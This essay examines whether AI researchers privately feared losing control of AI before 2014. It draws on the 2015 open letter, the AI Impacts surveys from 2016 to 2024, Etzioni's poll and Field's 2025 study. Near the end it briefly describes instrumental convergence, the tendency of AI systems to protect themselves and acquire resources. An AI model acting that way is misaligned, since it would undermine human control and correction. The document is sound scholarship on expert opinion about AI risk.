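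The publicity of 2014 could have affected many more people. In April, Stephen Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published an article warning that dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". They imagined a superior alien civilisation telling humanity it would arrive in a few decades, and humanity replying that it would leave the lights on. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out a few months later. In October, Musk told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", and in December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race."

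MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) credits Bostrom with starting the active public discussion and describes the April article as echoing his arguments. The article came before the book, but Bostrom had published some of his main arguments by 2012.

All this gave researchers who had never considered control risk a reason to form an opinion about it, and "more research would be a good idea" is an easy opinion to reach. Researchers who found Musk's demon ridiculous could use a sober letter, headed by the author of the standard textbook, to show the public that the field was responsible. Some researchers evidently felt under attack, since Russell and his co-authors wrote that people had called their agenda "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously" contested.

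The publicity is also consistent with hidden concern, and this is the best argument for reading the letter as evidence of it. Hawking and Russell could have made it safe for quietly worried researchers to sign, as Kuran's model would predict. But the model predicts equally well that people will go along with a newly respectable opinion they don't hold. By January 2015, the presidents of two major AI organisations, the heads of several industrial laboratories and the founders of DeepMind had all signed. A junior researcher who privately thought the subject was nonsense may have found it easier to sign than to explain not signing. Because signatures are public, pressure can distort them, just as it may have distorted the earlier silence.

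### Musk's money

Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, as the University of Georgia's newsletter reported that winter. By the end of March, according to Quanta Magazine, about 300 research groups had applied for a share of the money to work on "keeping artificial intelligence beneficial". An equal split would have given each group about $33,000, so most must have known they might get nothing.

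Grant money can't explain most of the signatures. The filmmakers and health-care professionals weren't hoping for computer science grants, and the letter didn't make signing a condition for receiving one. The money may have mattered more to AI researchers, who were in effect recommending funding for their own field.

It also removed an obstacle unrelated to fear, the lack of funding. Less than a year before the letter, Russell had doubted that the usual American funders would pay for such research yet. A scientist who had found the subject interesting but impossible to fund could take it up a year later without having been afraid or having hidden a fear. The 300 applications therefore show that many researchers were willing to do the work, but are poor evidence of what the applicants had believed in 2010.

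### A letter that could have settled it

To distinguish the explanations, a letter would have had to ask its signatories about their own past as well as about future research. It might have contained three separate statements, each with its own box to tick:

- "I think there is at least a 5 percent chance that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, with very bad results."
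- "I already thought so in 2010."
- "I did not say so in public then, because I feared for my reputation or my funding."

Sincere sceptics, presumably including most of Georgia's faculty, would have left all three boxes empty. Someone who had changed her mind in 2013, or had first thought about the matter after reading Bostrom, would have ticked only the first. Legg would probably have ticked the first two. Only people who had hidden their concern would have ticked all three.

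Even then, the organisers would have needed to send the letter to a random sample of the field, keep the answers anonymous and publish the number of people who refused. They would also have been relying on people's five-year-old memories, so an email or diary entry from 2010 would have been better evidence than a ticked box.

Stronger wording alone would not have made the 2015 letter evidence of earlier private concern. In September 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Anyone who signed it was taking a definite position on control risk, but their signature didn't show how long they had held that position.

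In 2015, Russell and Tegmark wanted as many researchers as possible to support work on AI safety. A letter that LeCun, Legg and Horvitz could all sign was ideal for that, so they had no reason to write such a questionnaire.

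## Surveys of 2016 and after

People who signed the 2015 letter endorsed research, but nobody asked them how much harm they expected from AI. In May and June 2016, a team from Oxford, Yale and AI Impacts asked a large sample of machine learning researchers that question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers, which some readers have taken as a sign that ordinary researchers had been worried for years.

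### Who answered in 2016

Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 (21 percent) replied. The questionnaire was confidential, took about 12 minutes and came with a financial reward, and the invitation didn't mention the subject. A researcher who thought talk of superintelligence was nonsense therefore had less reason to ignore this invitation than Müller and Bostrom's, which mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book.

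To check for non-response bias, the team looked up the careers of respondents and of 399 people who hadn't replied. (This comparison counts 406 respondents, and the paper doesn't explain the extra 54.) The non-respondents had about 65 percent more citations on average and had started their doctorates about 11 years before the survey, compared with about nine for respondents. The team called these differences small, but they mean that the survey somewhat under-represents senior researchers, who are best able to say what the field believed before 2014. Neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected human-level machines, but the paper reports no such test for their answers about harm.

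### Five percent and a low priority

The team asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave probabilities for five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answers were 20 percent for extremely good, 25 for good, 20 for neutral, 10 for bad and 5 for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". At least half of those who answered therefore gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of 5 percent or more.

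These figures are medians, so they don't have to add up to 100, and they total 80. When Scott Alexander discussed the survey on Slate Star Codex in 2017, he gave 40 percent for neutral, which brings the total to 100 but isn't the paper's figure. He also thought the answers looked much like those of Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors, although the 8 percent that group gave catastrophe was an average, not a median.

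Respondents also read an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable machine will do exactly what people ask for, which may not be what they want. They then answered questions about the argument and a more general question about AI safety research.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | Not a real problem 11%; not important 19%; moderately important 31%; important 34%; among the most important in the field 5% |
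| How valuable is work on it now, compared with other problems in the field? | Much less 22%; less 41%; equally 28%; more 7%; much more 1.4% |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in the field? | Much easier 7%; easier 19%; equally hard 42%; harder 23%; much harder 10% |
| How much should society prioritise AI safety research? | Much less 5%; less 6%; same as now 41%; more 35%; much more 12% |

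Seventy percent thought Russell had found a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63 percent thought it less valuable to work on than other problems in the field. Each person answered only a random selection of the questions, so these figures may come partly from different people, though randomly chosen groups should have similar views. If at least half of researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent or more, and 63 percent thought this problem less valuable to work on, at least 13 percent held both views.

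Alexander found this combination puzzling, since a good chance of hostile AI should make the problem one of anyone's top priorities. He suspected that some researchers had accepted the argument without letting it affect them, much as people agree they should give more to charity and then don't.

One more charitable explanation is that respondents thought the problem was real but that nobody could make much progress on it until the machines took shape. John McCarthy took that position in 1972. The respondents were judging the value of working on Russell's problem at the time of the survey, and their combined forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years. In the blog post *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017), Bayesian Investor guessed that the expectation of better tools later explained 30 to 60 percent of the same puzzle.

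The post also considers a hypothetical researcher who sees a 5 percent risk of extinction, a 0.01 percent chance that her own work would prevent it, and a 50 percent chance that she would lose her job if she switched to the subject. Her work would lower the risk by 5 in a million, so she would have to value humanity 100,000 times as much as her job for the switch to make sense. Many people would say they value humanity that much, but few plan their careers that way.

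The 5 percent is also conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing at some point, at least as the question was worded in 2023. A researcher who answered 5 percent but thought there was only a 50 percent chance of that would have put the overall risk at 2.5 percent.

This makes the contrast between public dismissal and private concern less sharp than it looks. A researcher in 2005 could have honestly told a reporter that the field had more pressing problems and, on the same day, just as honestly put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI at 5 percent in an anonymous survey.

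Researchers who privately thought the problem urgent would have had the most to hide. In the 2016 survey, only 5 percent of respondents put it among the most important problems in the field, and about 8 percent thought work on it more valuable than work on other problems. These shares are small for a survey taken after two years of publicity about the danger. A researcher who publicly called the risk zero while privately putting it at 5 percent would also have been misleading people, but few public dismissals before 2014 were that definite.

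### Etzioni's poll

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, a well-known AI researcher, published an article in *Technology Review* with nearly the opposite message, headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". According to the subtitle, if you ask "the people who should really know", few believe AI is a threat. Etzioni had polled Fellows of AAAI, senior researchers whom the society has honoured for their work.

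Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist who had helped run the 2016 survey, and Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni hadn't asked the Fellows about any threat. His one question was when people would achieve superintelligence, and 67.5 percent had chosen "more than 25 years". Dafoe and Russell remarked that the headline could just as easily have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That implies about 25 percent didn't expect it at all and 7.5 percent expected it within 25 years.

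Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that people who chose a later date saw no threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's method counted one of the best-known advocates of concern as unconcerned. Dafoe and Russell added that the same reasoning would justify ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change.

Etzioni asked AAAI Fellows whether and when superintelligence would arrive, but announced a finding about whether it would be dangerous. An anonymous question about harm would have been very informative, because many of the Fellows had been in the field for decades, and the 2016 survey of machine learning authors reached relatively few people like them.

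Dafoe and Russell also presented their own evidence in its strongest form. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad result. This helps with one problem in Müller and Bostrom's data, since the published averages left open whether a few very worried people accounted for most of the pessimism. But only 29 of the 100 had replied, and the majority would have included anyone who gave 15 percent to "on balance bad" and nothing to catastrophe.

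In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni wrote that he and his critics agreed on several points, including that scientists should use data to assess claims about AI risk. He still described his poll as data on that subject. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. The Fellow clearly felt strongly, and because he spoke anonymously, he had little reason to feign scepticism for his colleagues' benefit.

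### From 2016 back to 2010

The median respondent in 2016 had been in the field for six years, so at least half had started in about 2010 or later, after the AAAI panel met at Asilomar. Those respondents had no professional opinion to hide in 2005. Grace and colleagues also acknowledged that authors at NIPS and ICML represent machine learning and not AI as a whole, which includes fields such as robotics, where Rodney Brooks, the most frequently heard sceptic of the 2000s, worked.

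By the time the questionnaire arrived, researchers who had been working before 2014 could have read *Superintelligence*, signed the open letter and watched DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. The version of the argument they were asked to judge was also recent, since Russell had published it in 2014. Respondents who found the excerpt persuasive may have formed that opinion only as they read it.

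In the survey, 67 percent of respondents said that machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, while 10 percent said the reverse. For the median respondent, the second half began in about 2013. This fits the explanation that concern grew because the technology improved, but the survey doesn't show whether these respondents had revised their estimates of harm.

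Another difficulty is that few people have a precise figure in mind for the probability of human extinction. Someone with a vague doubt will usually write a round number such as 1, 5 or 10, and a researcher with no considered view might naturally write 5 percent to mean that extinction is unlikely but possible. Offering five outcomes may also encourage people to give each of them some probability, since a zero can look dogmatic. In the 2023 survey, 64 percent gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome.

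Wording also had large effects. In 2016 respondents put an even chance of machines outperforming people at every *task* 45 years away, but an even chance of machines being able to take over every *occupation* 122 years away, though the two questions are nearly equivalent. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked random groups in 2023 slightly different questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median probability that future AI advances would cause it was 5 percent, but the median probability that people's *inability to control* advanced AI would cause it was 10 percent, even though the second question covers a narrower case.

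The second answer was higher than the first. It should have been lower, because losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause such a disaster. Mentioning loss of control apparently made the danger easier to imagine. The second question is the closest to control risk in any of these surveys.

Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. When the experimenters first showed them the odds of other rare events, their estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between 5 percent and one in 20 million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway. But if estimates depend this heavily on how the question is asked, nobody can say with much confidence what number a researcher would have given in 2010.

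People are much less likely to bring up extinction when a survey doesn't mention it. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that included an open question about their main concern. Only 3 percent named existential risk. As Portfolio notes, a person can think an extreme risk is far from negligible and still worry more about other things. Reporters before 2014 mostly heard what researchers chose to talk about, so the comments they heard were more like answers to the open question than answers to a question about human extinction.

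### The later surveys

AI Impacts and other teams repeated much of the 2016 survey in later years, so readers can see how much researchers' answers change when the public debate changes.

| Fielded | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2019 | 524 | 2060 | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
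| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% on a different question (5% in 2023) |

The 2019 figures come from Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They asked most respondents about a slightly easier milestone, machines that outperform the typical worker at more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks. They also combined the forecasts differently, so their date isn't strictly comparable with the others. The median estimate for an extremely bad result was 2 percent, which complicates any claim that researchers have always said 5 percent. The milestone may have sounded less dangerous, or concern may have dipped between the excitement of 2016 and that of 2022.

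Zhang and colleagues also wrote to the 2016 respondents again, which nobody else had done. Eighty-four of the 352 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. These 49 had moved their date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076, though in so small a group the shift could be random variation. The team pooled these people with the new respondents for the question about harm, so the paper doesn't show how many individuals had become more or less worried.

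For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to authors from six leading conferences and journals, and 15 percent of those they reached replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the survey paper, reports that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This rules out some kinds of non-response bias, but it doesn't show whether worried researchers within each group were more willing to reply than the others.

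The next survey went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (about 10 percent). The team then removed people invited by mistake, which left the 1,580 respondents in the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the team drew its names.

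The median has stayed at 5 percent for so long partly because 5 is a round number. It didn't move between 2022 and 2023, even though the average probability of an extremely bad result fell from 14 to 9 percent and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent.

The same effect can exaggerate a change. On the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment, the median doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in December 2024, but the average rose only from 16 to 18 percent. In 2023, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. In 2024, 51 percent did across all wordings combined. The median jumps from one round number to the next once slightly more than half of respondents answer 10 or more.

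A median also does not show how much people disagree. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles for 2024 as 1, 10 and 25 percent. So about a quarter of researchers still put the risk at 1 percent or less in a confidential survey, two years after ChatGPT, when concern was respectable. They had little apparent reason to pretend, and there were presumably at least as many sincere sceptics in 2005.

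### A steady number and a changing debate

Public debate about AI changed greatly between 2016 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hinton and Bengio started to warn about AI, and many people signed two well-publicised letters on AI safety. Yet the median researcher put the probability of catastrophe at 5 percent both before and after these events. Public discussion can evidently grow a great deal without a matching rise in the typical private estimate. The quiet before 2014 is therefore poor evidence that researchers privately put the risk near zero. People who doubt the old consensus can draw no stronger argument from the later surveys.

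But the steady median doesn't show that researchers would have said 5 percent in 2010. Their estimates could have risen sharply between 2012 and 2016, when many of them first heard the argument, and then levelled off once it was familiar. The pre-2014 polls by Donald Michie and by Müller and Bostrom are better evidence, despite their small samples, because they don't rely on extrapolation. The most-cited authors' average of 8 percent in 2012 and 2013 was close to the average of 9 percent in 2023, which suggests that at least some leading researchers already held estimates of this size.

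It also doesn't follow that researchers had been afraid to speak. Their opinions about what to do changed considerably while the median stayed the same. The share who wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research rose from 48 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023 and 72 percent in 2024. By 2023, the share who rated Russell's problem in the top two categories of importance had risen from 39 to 54 percent, and the share who thought it harder than other problems in the field had risen from 33 to 57 percent.

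The change in dates probably explains much of this. A 5 percent chance of catastrophe seems more pressing if the machines may arrive in 24 years instead of 45. A researcher whose estimate of the risk never changed could have ignored the subject in 2016 because it seemed remote, then begun to talk about it in 2023. Attitudes to policy may have shifted faster. In December 2024, 34 percent of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions and may have reached different people. But if opinions about policy can change this much in a few years, the 2016 answers are weak evidence of what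 researchers thought in 2010.

Researchers could also be dismissive in private. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some survey respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven percent answered "almost entirely" and 44 percent "to a large extent". In the same survey, 58 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. If those asked the first question were typical, at least one respondent in eight attributed such concerns largely to misunderstanding and also saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

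This helps explain the tone of some statements before 2014. A professor who told a journalist that the public had been watching too many films may have been giving his honest opinion of the public, whatever he thought of the risk.

### How many had examined the question

Respondents to the 2016 survey reported how much they had thought about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Even after AlphaGo and the open letter, a third had thought about it only "a little" (27 percent) or "very little" (6 percent), while 39 percent had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal". The question was about dates, and some respondents may have thought much less about the danger.

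Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested familiarity with the arguments more directly. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), and 111 replied. Two-thirds were academic researchers and about 9 percent worked on AI safety. He asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

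| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |

Instrumental convergence is the specialists' name for the tendency Omohundro warned about in 2008, for AI systems with very different goals to protect themselves and acquire resources. Among academics, 70 percent knew no more than the name. (The paper's abstract puts the number of experts who had heard of it at 21 percent, but according to the paper's own table 37 percent knew at least a little about it.)

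People can understand an idea without knowing what specialists call it. 43 percent of these experts barely recognised the term "empirical risk minimisation", even though much of machine learning consists of doing it, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Some who had never heard of instrumental convergence had no doubt wondered whether a robot might resist being switched off. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal about what goals to give a superintelligent machine, is so obscure that not knowing it proves very little.

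The least concerned respondents in Field's survey were also the least familiar with the safety terms. He suggests that lack of exposure to the arguments shapes how people judge the risk. It could also be that people who find the subject far-fetched don't read about it. He recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship on AI safety, so part of the pattern reflects the difference between specialists and everyone else.

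Many of the answers look like first thoughts. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence was "too far away to be worth worrying about", so at least 19 percent agreed with both statements. Some of them may have had in mind catastrophes that don't involve such advanced machines. Others had probably never had to compare the two opinions.

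These results are a safer guide to the years before 2014 than the estimates of risk are, because researchers then had far fewer ways to come across the arguments. If most academics still knew little about instrumental convergence by January 2025, after a decade of books, open letters and news reports, then probably even fewer had studied it in 2010. The many newcomers to the field since then may have read less widely than the smaller community of that time, but Russell had found little interest among his colleagues in the late 1990s either.
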